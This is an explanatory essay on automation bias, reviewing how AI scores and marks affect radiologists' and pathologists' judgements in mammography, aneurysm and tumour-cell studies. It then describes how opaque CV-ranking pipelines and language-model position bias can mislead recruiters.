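Testing a tool on a set with many cancers can greatly raise the share of its flags that are correct. The maker of ProFound Detection tested it on 952 examinations, 251 of them with cancer. When the software could also use earlier mammograms, its sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 62%, so about 46% of the examinations it flagged had cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 1.4% of the women it flagged among the 10,000 in the example would have cancer.

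### Moving the threshold

The FDA's 2024 summary for Transpara 2.1 gives the tool's sensitivity at three thresholds, measured on 5,730 ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. Applied to the same 10,000 women, the figures work out as follows:

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | Share of flags that are cancer | Cancers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97.4% | 58 | 2,982 | 1.9% | 2 |
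| 80% | 95.2% | 57 | 1,988 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 97% | 80.8% | 48 | 298 | 14% | 12 |

Lowering the threshold from 97% to 80% specificity catches nine more cancers and flags 1,690 more healthy women. Lowering it further, to 70% specificity, catches one more cancer and flags almost a thousand more healthy women. About 13% of the test examinations were of women with cancer, so the sensitivities may differ somewhat in ordinary screening.

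The best threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only sends the examination to a second radiologist, 2,045 flags add about 41 hours of reading at 50 examinations an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume. If it leads straight to a recall, nearly 2,000 healthy women have to come back for tests.

The threshold should also change how radiologists treat flagged and unflagged examinations. At 97% specificity, about one in seven flagged examinations has a cancer, so each flag deserves serious attention, but about one in 800 unflagged examinations also has one. At 70%, only about one in 4,500 unflagged examinations has a cancer, and most of the work is dismissing false alarms.

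*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* tested different score cut-offs for clearing examinations without a human reader, using 122,969 old examinations from Norway. Two radiologists had originally read each one, recalling 3.2% of the women and finding cancer in 0.61%. If the software had cleared every examination scoring 1 to 5, the recall rate would have been 2.6% and the detection rate 0.60%. This would have halved the reading and missed about one cancer per 10,000 women. Clearing everything up to 9 would have cut recalls to 1.2% but reduced detection to 0.53%, missing about eight cancers per 10,000. Because the researchers used old decisions, they could not tell whether radiologists would have read the remaining examinations differently if they had known the scores were high.

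### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial measured what happened when radiologists saw the AI's scores. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the organisers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading. Sixteen radiologists took part. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so they knew whether they were working with AI.

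Lång's team deliberately showed radiologists the risk score from the start, to make use of automation bias. They expected that radiologists who knew cancer was rare in a group would recall fewer healthy women, and that those who knew it was common would miss fewer cancers. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial instead limited automation bias by withholding the AI's findings until the consensus meeting.

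| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (found between screenings) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) than those without it, with 44% fewer readings, and recalled only seven more healthy women. About 30% of the women they recalled had cancer, compared with 25% in the group without AI. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never would. Radiologists using AI did not find more of the lowest-grade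 in situ cancers, which are the least likely to cause harm.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial needed to show that AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading, and it did. The Lancet's press release, which appears in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), calls this a 12% reduction. However, the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 against 59), but the researchers report this only as a descriptive finding.

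The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The researchers divided the cancers found at screening by all the cancers found at screening or in the following two years, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance may explain part of this. The rest would be cancers that otherwise would have been found at a later screening or would never have caused trouble. Finding the first kind earlier may well be a benefit. Only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group, so most of the rise in sensitivity probably comes from cancers that would not have surfaced within two years. Later screening rounds should show how many of them mattered.

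According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening without waiting for those results.

### What the trial cannot separate

MASAI compared two complete ways of working. The AI group combined single reading of most examinations, visible risk scores, marks and the instruction on the top 1%. Any of these changes could have helped find the additional cancers, and some may have made detection worse. To find out whether the risk score itself helped, researchers would need another group in which radiologists saw the marks but not the score. The beneficial bias therefore remains plausible, but the trial did not test it separately.

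The fall in workload is easier to explain, because 92% of the examinations in the interim results scored 1 to 9 and so needed only one reader. But nobody measured how long the readings took, and a radiologist working alone might take more time over each image.

Despite their instructions, the radiologists recalled only 39% of the women flagged in the top 1%. In the interim results, they recalled 189 of 490 such women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have brought in 301 more women, most of them probably healthy.

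Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because radiologists had not recalled a larger share of healthy women. That is good evidence about commission errors but not about omission errors, which would appear later as interval cancers. The final interval-cancer results are reassuring for the workflow as a whole, but radiologists could have missed more cancers in scans the AI scored low and caught more in scans it scored high. Experiments that deliberately give doctors wrong AI advice test for automation bias more directly.

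It is also unclear how long the radiologists' independence would last. The increase in detection was 20% after the first 80,000 women and 29% by the end, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have come to trust the AI more as they saw its flags confirmed. More trust may help when the tool is right, but Lång and colleagues warn that it could turn into over-reliance. The trial also took place at one hospital unit, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, so less experienced radiologists elsewhere might do worse.

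### Showing the tool's own uncertainty

A risk score does not show how reliable the tool is on a particular image. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study that tried to add this information. Sarah Verboom, who led the study at Radboud University Medical Center, says the score is not always a good guide to reliability because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

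Her team used 41,469 old screening examinations from Utrecht, half to set the thresholds and half to test them. For each examination, the AI model produced a cancer score and an estimate of its uncertainty. The team measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when a prediction is close to fifty-fifty. In their simulation, the model decided alone when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the rest.

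The model's predictions were certain for 38% of the examinations, and its AUC was 0.96 on those, compared with 0.87 on the others. Detection and recall rates were almost the same as when two radiologists read every examination. Predictions were more likely to be uncertain for younger women with dense breasts.

For example, radiologists had recalled two women with cancer whose scores, 40 and 44, were too low for the model to recall them. The model was uncertain about both, so radiologists would still have seen the images. However, the model would have cleared one cancer with certainty, an in situ cancer in a woman with a score of 30. One of the two radiologists who originally read her mammogram had also seen nothing suspicious. The study tested a way of dividing up the work, so it does not show whether radiologists judge better when they can see an uncertainty estimate.

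Researchers including Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital presented results on that question at the society's meeting, which ended on 3 December 2026. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) describes a framework that sorts AI predictions into three zones. Positive predictions are reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and negative predictions are reliable in the "rule-out" zone. Under the framework, radiologists should rely on their own assessment when a prediction falls in the uncertain zone.

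Average sensitivity was 95% with the framework, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI, although the summary at the top of Hall's article gives 93% for the framework. The negative predictive values, in the same order, were 94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4%. The differences in specificity, positive predictive value and AUC were not statistically significant.

These are large gains, but the test was very different from screening. The unaided readers' negative predictive value of 66.4% means that a third of the examinations they cleared were cancers. Together with their sensitivity of 61.7%, this implies that roughly half of the test cases were cancers, compared with fewer than one in 100 at screening. Radiologists may behave differently when they see that many cancers, and a "rule-out" label may have a different effect at screening, where nearly every examination would get one.

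Because the AUC did not change, the framework may also have made readers more willing to call a case suspicious without making them better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. That would normally lower specificity, but a small study could miss the drop, and Hall does not report the number of readers or cases. Bahl thinks the framework could help radiologists rely on AI more selectively, but says it still needs to be tested in larger reader studies and in a range of screening populations.

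## How wrong recommendations change doctors' judgement

Researchers measure automation bias directly by giving doctors recommendations that are sometimes wrong. They compare the doctors' answers when the tool is wrong with their answers when it is right, or when they have no tool.

### Wrong BI-RADS suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study from Cologne, gave the first clear estimate of how wrong recommendations change radiologists' grading of mammograms. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, with a suggested grade on the screen. They thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the tool. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

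| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced radiologists correctly graded two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, while very experienced radiologists correctly graded five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high.

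These gaps of 37 to 60 percentage points probably exaggerate the harm from the wrong suggestions. They come from comparing different mammograms, rather than the same mammograms with and without advice. The right suggestions presumably improved some answers, so the radiologists' accuracy without suggestions may have been between the figures in the two columns.

A wrong grade also doesn't always change what happens to the patient. If a clinic recalls women with a grade of 3 or more, a radiologist who gives a 5 instead of a 4 still recalls the woman, but one who gives a 2 instead sends her home. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* measured both the grade and the decision that followed. In this simulation, radiologists in training saw cases with risk estimates from a language model, some of them deliberately wrong. The trainees gave the correct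 BI-RADS grade in 72.7% of assessments with right estimates and 62.0% with wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They chose the correct next step in 84.0% of assessments with right estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones, a statistically significant difference. With wrong estimates, accuracy fell sharply among those early in their training and stayed about the same among the more advanced.

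Doctors also follow wrong advice from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, some believing it came from an AI system and others from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. The Cologne experiment may therefore have partly measured a general tendency to take advice when unsure.

### Cancers the tool does not mark

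A wrong BI-RADS grade appears on the screen, but a detection tool that misses a cancer may show the radiologist nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this on ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit's program, which marked regions scoring 10 or more out of 100. Cameras tracked their eyes.

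The researchers chose cases on which the program was often wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women. When readers used the program, their median sensitivity on the 14 cancers it had missed fell from 71% to 39%, which means a typical reader found five or six of them instead of ten.

The false flags had the opposite effect. Median specificity on those 14 healthy women rose from 21% without the program to 39% with it, so a typical reader correctly cleared five or six of them instead of three. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the program had marked three regions, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read the image without the marks, but only two did after seeing them.

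False flags led to fewer false alarms on mammograms that people also found suspicious, as the 21% specificity without AI shows. The researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false marks, which is easy to do because a mark points to one place that they can examine and judge for themselves. The low scores may also have helped, since a reader who is worried about a region may relax on seeing that the program gave it only 35 out of 100 or did not mark it. If so, deferring to the program led readers both to clear more healthy women and to miss more cancers. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

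The readers made more omission errors with the program, but not more commission errors. A reader can check a false mark by looking at one region, but checking that nothing is missing requires searching the whole image again, which the program appears to have done already.

The eye tracking offers some support for this. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second with the program and 0.47 without it. Over a 25-second reading, that is less than one fixation fewer, which seems too small to explain why they missed almost half of the cancers they had found before. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided against a recall because the program had not marked it. On the false flags, fixations were slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib interprets this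 as a quicker, more superficial review.

Every reader worked without AI first, which is a weakness in the design. If the readers had simply become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity risen even without AI. Their eye movements did not change on cases where the program was right, which counts somewhat against this explanation but does not rule it out. Hall lists other limits: the test included few healthy women whom the program had correctly cleared, it used one company's software, and the readers had little experience with AI.

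The researchers advise companies to set their thresholds to avoid missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks, but they warn against adding many more marks. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for images with no marks and 34 seconds for images with four or more.

### When the tool is right

An earlier eye-tracking experiment found a benefit from AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 breast screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI. According to Hall (2025), the software was Transpara 2.1. With AI, the average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though either change could be due to chance. Reading times were about the same.

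With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast area (9.5% instead of 11.1%) but spent longer on the region containing the cancer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low AI scores reassured the radiologists and high scores prompted a second look.

This shift in attention could account for both the benefit in this experiment and some of the harm in the British one. The radiologist spends longer on the areas the tool marks, which helps if the cancer is there, but less on the rest of the breast, where any cancer the tool missed would be. Gommers considers the risk from errors relatively low because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists do. That accuracy may limit how often the tool is wrong, but it is little evidence that a radiologist will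 catch the errors it does make.

A week after the British study came out in July 2026, the same journal published a much larger one with an encouraging result. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes how 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists at American practices worked before and after adopting DeepHealth's software. The general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, close to the specialists' 4.76 with the same software. The specialists' detection rate did not change significantly. The general radiologists' recall rate also rose, from 9.06% to 10.4%. For every 1,000 women, they found about one more cancer and recalled about 13 more women.

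The software also provided a second check by sending possible missed findings to breast imaging experts, according to DeepHealth's abstract, *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*. Some of the extra cancers may therefore have been detected because of these experts rather than because the general radiologists read the scans better. The general radiologists also knew about the check, which may have affected how many women they recalled.

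This study, whose lead author works for DeepHealth, can't show whether the radiologists overlooked more of the cancers that the software missed. It had no data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The experts' review would not catch such cancers either, because it covered only examinations that the software rated as suspicious.

### Helping on average while harming some patients

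In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane attributes the opposite results of the two July studies to the person reading beside the algorithm. But the choice of cases could explain much of the difference even if all the readers behaved the same way, because the British figure of 39% covers only cancers that the tool missed, whereas the American figures cover every woman screened.

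Suppose a tool marks 900 out of 1,000 cancers and misses the other 100. Radiologists working alone find 80% of the 900 and 71% of the 100, for a total of 791. With the tool, they find 90% of the 900 but only 39% of the 100, for a total of 849. (The 71% and 39% are the British results, and the other figures are illustrative.) They find 58 more cancers overall, but they miss 32 more of the 100 that the tool missed. With these percentages, radiologists would find fewer cancers with the tool than without it only if the tool missed more than about 24% of cancers.

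*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a similar pattern in radiography. The participants, some of them students, gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's yes-or-no decision and a heatmap, and could then change their diagnosis. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If people responded to it in the same way, a tool that was right only 30% of the time would still raise their average accuracy.

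The students' overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points, but their accuracy on examinations of patients who had something wrong with them fell by 3.4 points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 9.6 points, twice as much as for the participants as a whole. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the tool was helping its students, and would miss that they were getting worse at recognising disease.

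### How far pathologists move towards the advice

Pathologists often estimate quantities, so researchers can measure how far AI advice shifts their answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Doctors need this figure because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first made their estimates without AI and, at least two weeks later, repeated the task with predictions from a real AI model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

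The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the minimum for one common type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert switched to the model's side of 25%. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases. In the other 38, it made a correct estimate wrong, which researchers call a negative consultation. Negative consultations made up about 7% of the 560 estimates, compared with between 6% and 11% in earlier studies in other medical fields.

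This rate is a share of all 560 cases, including many in which a negative consultation was impossible because the model was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. If the model had been wrong and the expert right in 150 cases, for example, the experts would have switched to a wrong answer in about a quarter of them. But people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, so some of the 38 switches might have happened without any AI.

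The experts' estimates were more accurate with AI. When there was no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But when they moved an estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the model, they were wrong more often than right. A tool can therefore improve estimates on average without improving the decisions based on them.

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards a recommendation:

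weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the tool predicts 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the tool, and 1 means they adopted its answer. If the true figure is 22%, this is also a negative consultation, because the pathologist moved from 20%, on the correct side of the cutoff, to 30%, on the wrong side.

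Moving halfway towards advice, a weight of 0.5, can be sensible. If an adviser is about as accurate as you are and makes different mistakes, the average of your two estimates will usually be more accurate than either alone. People tend to move only about 30% of the way. But in an earlier study, general practitioners who received an algorithm's advice on patients' cancer risk had an average weight of 0.54.

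Rosbach and colleagues used a modified version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1, and the average was 0.51. However, this version counts any change as movement towards the tool. If the pathologist in the example had gone down from 20% to 10%, the original formula would give −0.5, but the modified one gives 0.25. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that avoids this problem. In that model, the experts' own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 in their final estimate, and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44.

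The experts gave less weight to bad advice but could not disregard it. When the AI's prediction was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, they gave it a weight of 0.74. When it was further from the truth, they still gave it 0.30. This difference may overstate their ability to recognise bad advice. The AI was often closer to the truth because the expert's first estimate happened to be unusually poor, and a second attempt would probably have been better even without advice.

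### Working against the clock

For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. This increased the weight they gave the AI's prediction from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 negative consultations in each half, but in those cases the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. The researchers did not test whether this difference was significant because there were so few cases and the errors varied so much.

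The AI also helped more when time was short. The time limit raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. In hospitals, pathologists' time pressure usually comes from having many cases to finish, rather than a countdown on each image. They might react differently over a whole day, when they can choose which cases to hurry.

Pathologists' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are relying too much on AI. The experts felt more confident with AI, and those who felt more confident while using it tended to rely on it more. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found something similar among trainee radiologists. When trainees changed their confidence but not their grade, the most common reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A doctor may therefore become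 more confident in an answer without looking at the image again.

### Who gains and who loses

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Those with over 15 years in the field scored about 0.18 lower on average, on the 0-to-1 measure, than those with under five years. But only two of the 28 participants had under five years' experience.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at radiologists' level of experience. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in an artery of the brain that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, with and without an AI tool, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the tool had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm. Before starting, the radiologists saw five examples in which the tool was right, and the researchers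 told them to look at its marks first.

| Measure, without AI → with AI | Trainees | Certified radiologists | Certified neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity per patient | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 97% → 94% |
| Specificity per patient | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |
| Falsely marked sites rated "certainly no aneurysm" (of 30) | 19 → 7 | 18 → 14 | 19 → 19 |
| Follow-up MRI scans recommended for those sites | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |

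The tool both helped and misled the trainees the most. With it, they found every aneurysm, but they also recommended more than twice as many unnecessary MRI scans for the falsely marked sites. The neuroradiologists hardly changed their judgements. Each group had only three people, so one unusual reader could alter these figures considerably, and the fall in the trainees' specificity was not statistically significant.

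*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, on finding air around the lung, likewise concludes that junior doctors stand to gain the most from a correct alert and lose the most from a wrong one. Experienced doctors can benefit too, though. In the paper's tests, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* examined cancers that pathologists missed because of AI and found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable to such errors.

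Experience appears to protect doctors better against false marks than against missing ones. The neuroradiologists and the experienced British mammogram readers resisted the false marks, but the British readers missed many more of the cancers that the tool had not marked. Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the tool misses an aneurysm. Many of their participants worried little about this because they assumed that its makers had designed it to miss very few, which suggests that they might not search an unmarked scan very carefully.

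Even a doctor who recognises a false mark may act on it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to recommend follow-up for anything the AI marked, to avoid legal trouble, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. This could lead to many unnecessary scans. Kim and colleagues estimate that, if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, only about one in nine of a typical tool's positive findings would be real.

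Training in how AI works may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model. For some of the physicians, the model gave seriously wrong advice in three of the cases. They reasoned less accurately than those who received the model's normal advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

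### From test sets to hospitals

None of these experiments measures how often wrong recommendations harm patients in practice. The tools were wrong far more often than tools in normal use. Suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test cases in Cologne and 28 of the 60 in Britain, and half of the brain scans had false marks. Researchers choose such cases because they would otherwise need thousands of examinations to see enough errors. The results show what doctors do when a tool is wrong, but a hospital also needs to know how often its tool is wrong.

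In the earlier example of 10,000 women at screening, 60 have cancer and the tool misses six of those cancers. If radiologists find 71% of the six without the tool and 39% with it, they would find about four without it and two with it, a loss of about two detections per 10,000 women. For comparison, radiologists in MASAI's AI group found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women than those in the other group.

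Even two may be an overestimate, because in ordinary screening a cancer that the tool misses is often hard for people to see as well. In the Norwegian data, for example, radiologists working without the AI's scores found few of the lowest-scoring cancers, so seeing those scores could have led them to miss only a few more. The British researchers, by contrast, had chosen missed cancers that most readers could find on their own.

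Other features of the experiments could make the effect look smaller than it is. Readers who see a tool make frequent mistakes have reason to distrust it, whereas a radiologist in a screening programme may see hundreds of correct results in a row. Participants also knew they were being studied. In the aneurysm study, they had instructions to look for aneurysms, so they probably searched more carefully than they would on a busy day. But a mistake in an experiment hurts nobody, and participants had no colleague to consult, so they may have taken less care than they would with a real patient.

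The Cologne experiment also used a simulated tool, so the researchers chose where it would be wrong. Real tools make different errors, some obvious to any doctor and others very convincing. The British, aneurysm and tumour-cell experiments used real software, so they are better evidence of which errors people catch. But each had fewer than 30 participants, who varied widely. How often people follow wrong advice also depends on the task and the display. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which radiologists followed wrong advice about a third of the time when it came without a heatmap, much less often than the Cologne results might suggest.

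Benefits seen in experiments may not carry over to practice. Pesapane recalls that many American clinics adopted an older generation of software for marking mammograms, known as computer-aided detection. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the benefit its supporters had expected.

Large trials could provide better figures, but Sánchez points out that researchers usually design them to detect benefits rather than harm. A trial like MASAI could help if its organisers afterwards ran the software on the images from the group screened without AI. They could then compare how many of the low-scoring cancers radiologists had found in each group. The comparison would be imperfect because low-scoring examinations had only one reader in the AI group and two in the other. But it would measure omission errors among real patients, with the tool making mistakes as often as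 it does in practice.

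## Reading a ranked list of job candidates

A recruiter with a ranked list can open the CVs but cannot see the several processing steps that produced the order. A good candidate can drop out at any of these steps, and the recruiter cannot tell from the finished list whether that has happened. A radiologist who doubts a mark, by contrast, can look at the image underneath it.

### From a pile of CVs to a list

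Suppose an employer wants a software engineer who knows SQL, a language for querying databases. A ranking tool first extracts fields such as job titles and skills from each CV. It may fail to list SQL as a skill for a candidate who wrote "PostgreSQL", a database that uses SQL. The recruiter can read the original CV but usually not the extracted fields, so the mistake stays hidden. Zhao and Wei warn that extracted data can be perfectly formatted and still be wrong. They recommend linking each extracted fact to the passage it came from, and marking each job requirement as supported, contradicted or unknown.

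The tool then filters out people who fail the hard requirements. Many CVs don't mention the right to work, and a crude filter rejects those candidates even if they have it. Recruiters often know which filters are on, because they or a colleague set them, but they see only the people who passed. Some tools instead lower a candidate's score for failing a requirement, so the recruiter can't tell from the score whether a candidate lacks a licence or is a little weak all round.

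Language models can also credit candidates with qualifications they lack. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 artificial CVs written for 14 Indian job descriptions. They removed three required qualifications from some CVs and asked the models to check whether each was present. The worst model detected 26% of the removals and the best detected 87%.

The tool then scores each candidate by comparing the extracted fields with the vacancy and combining several part-scores into a total. The recruiter may see the total, but rarely sees the part-scores, their weights or the version of the vacancy that the tool used.

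After a fast method scores everyone, many tools use a slower, more careful one to re-rank the people at the top. One research system that Zhao and Wei describe re-ranks only the first 20, so the slower method is never applied to the person in 21st place, however good they are. The recruiter sees only the final order, with no sign that two methods produced it.

Finally, the tool cuts off the list at a fixed number of people or a minimum score. The recruiter doesn't see how many people fell below the cutoff or how close they came to it. If nobody looks at those people, they are in practice rejected.

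### A tool whose users did not know its rules

At the firm that Brännström and colleagues studied, recruiters did not know the matching tool's criteria or weights, and would have guessed some of them wrongly. For instance, the tool did not record the dates or lengths of people's jobs. That protected candidates with career gaps, but it also meant that ten years in a post counted the same as one. The tool also ignored the names of employers and universities. Recruiters therefore had no basis for assuming that the top candidate had the longest experience or came from the best-known company.

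The multiplier for living near the employer could also reorder the list. The study doesn't give the real figure, but if the multiplier added 10%, a local candidate with a score of 76 would reach 83.6 and overtake someone further away with 80. Brännström and colleagues advised the firm to re-examine this rule, since where people live can correlate with their income or background. A recruiter filling a remote job could ignore the multiplier if they knew about it, but would otherwise assume the local candidate was the better match.

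Discarding the recruiter's job description in favour of the client's could also mislead recruiters. Suppose the client mentions on the phone that the new engineer must speak German, and the recruiter adds this to their own description. The ranking would not change, but the recruiter may well assume that the top candidates speak German.

Because the list showed no scores, recruiters could also mistake a small difference between candidates for a large one. Brännström and colleagues did not measure how often these faults changed who got a job, but recruiters could not have seen any of them from the list alone.

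### When fifth and sixth place are nearly equal

When a ranked list hides the gaps between candidates' scores, those gaps matter most at the cutoff for interviews. Suppose an employer interviews the top five candidates, and the fifth and sixth score 80 and 79. Suppose also that the scores have errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two thirds of them fall within 3 points of what a perfect version of the tool would give.

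The gap between the two scores contains both errors, so its standard deviation is larger than 3:

√(3² + 3²) = 4.24

The fifth candidate scored 1 point higher than the sixth, a gap of 1 / 4.24 = 0.236 standard deviations. Errors in the scores may have reversed their true order. In a normal distribution, 41% of values lie more than 0.236 standard deviations below the mean, so the employer interviews the fifth candidate but not the sixth, even though there is a 41% chance that the sixth is better.

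The same calculation for other gaps gives an idea of how much a difference in score is worth:

| Gap between two scores | Chance that the lower-scoring candidate is better |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 41% |
| 3 points | 24% |
| 5 points | 12% |
| 7 points | 5% |
| 10 points | 1% |

The 41% depends on the errors being normally distributed, averaging zero and being independent of each other. It also depends on the recruiter knowing nothing else about the two candidates, or about how suitability varies among applicants. If true suitability varied with a standard deviation of only 3 points, large differences would be rare and the chance would rise to 43%. If instead the two errors tended to go in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.5, the chance would fall from 41% to 37%. That could happen if the tool misread the vacancy and so misjudged both people in a similar way.

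Errors that don't average out can reverse the order. If the tool regularly takes 2 points off CVs with an unusual layout, and the sixth candidate has such a CV, there is a 59% chance that this candidate is the better of the two. "Better" here only means better on whatever the tool measures, which may be a poor guide to how well someone would do the job.

When the sixth candidate is better, the average difference is about 3 points, so the employer loses little by interviewing the other candidate instead. But the sixth candidate loses an interview, and may lose others the same way if many employers use the same tool.

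Some tools' scores may have a standard deviation above 3. Roy and colleagues compared copies of the same CV that differed only in the name, and found no overall tendency to favour one group of surnames, but individual scores sometimes differed widely. One model gave a software engineer's CV 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases because they were striking, so 23 points is not a typical error, but a difference that large is enough to move a candidate from the top of most lists to well below the cut.

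### Language models as rankers

Zhao and Wei, whose review of recruitment systems covers work up to September 2026, describe three ways of ranking with a language model. The model can score each CV separately, compare CVs two at a time, or read a whole batch and put it in order. Scoring CVs separately takes little computation, but the scores may not be comparable from one candidate to the next. Comparing candidates directly avoids this problem, but the result can depend on the order in which the model reads the CVs.

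Roy and colleagues showed their models pairs of CVs in which one was clearly stronger. All four models chose the stronger CV more often when it came second. Two of them chose it in fewer than half of the comparisons when it came first, although the models could also declare a tie. The researchers then gave the models four CVs in all 24 possible orders. The closer the strongest CV was to the bottom of the list, the more likely it was to win.

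Other experiments found different patterns. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, Du and Liu (2026) gave models 15 CVs, one of which matched the job, and moved the matching CV through every position. A large commercial model ranked it more accurately near either end of the batch than in the middle. A small model did well when the matching CV came first and much worse when it was further down. In tests unrelated to hiring, *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models picked earlier options more often as the number of options grew, even though the right answers were evenly spread across positions.

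A recruiter can't correct for the effect of reading order by, say, giving the first few CVs extra credit, because the favoured position varies with the model and the length of the list. The recruiter doesn't normally know the reading order anyway. If the tool feeds in CVs in the order they arrive, the time somebody applied could affect their rank.

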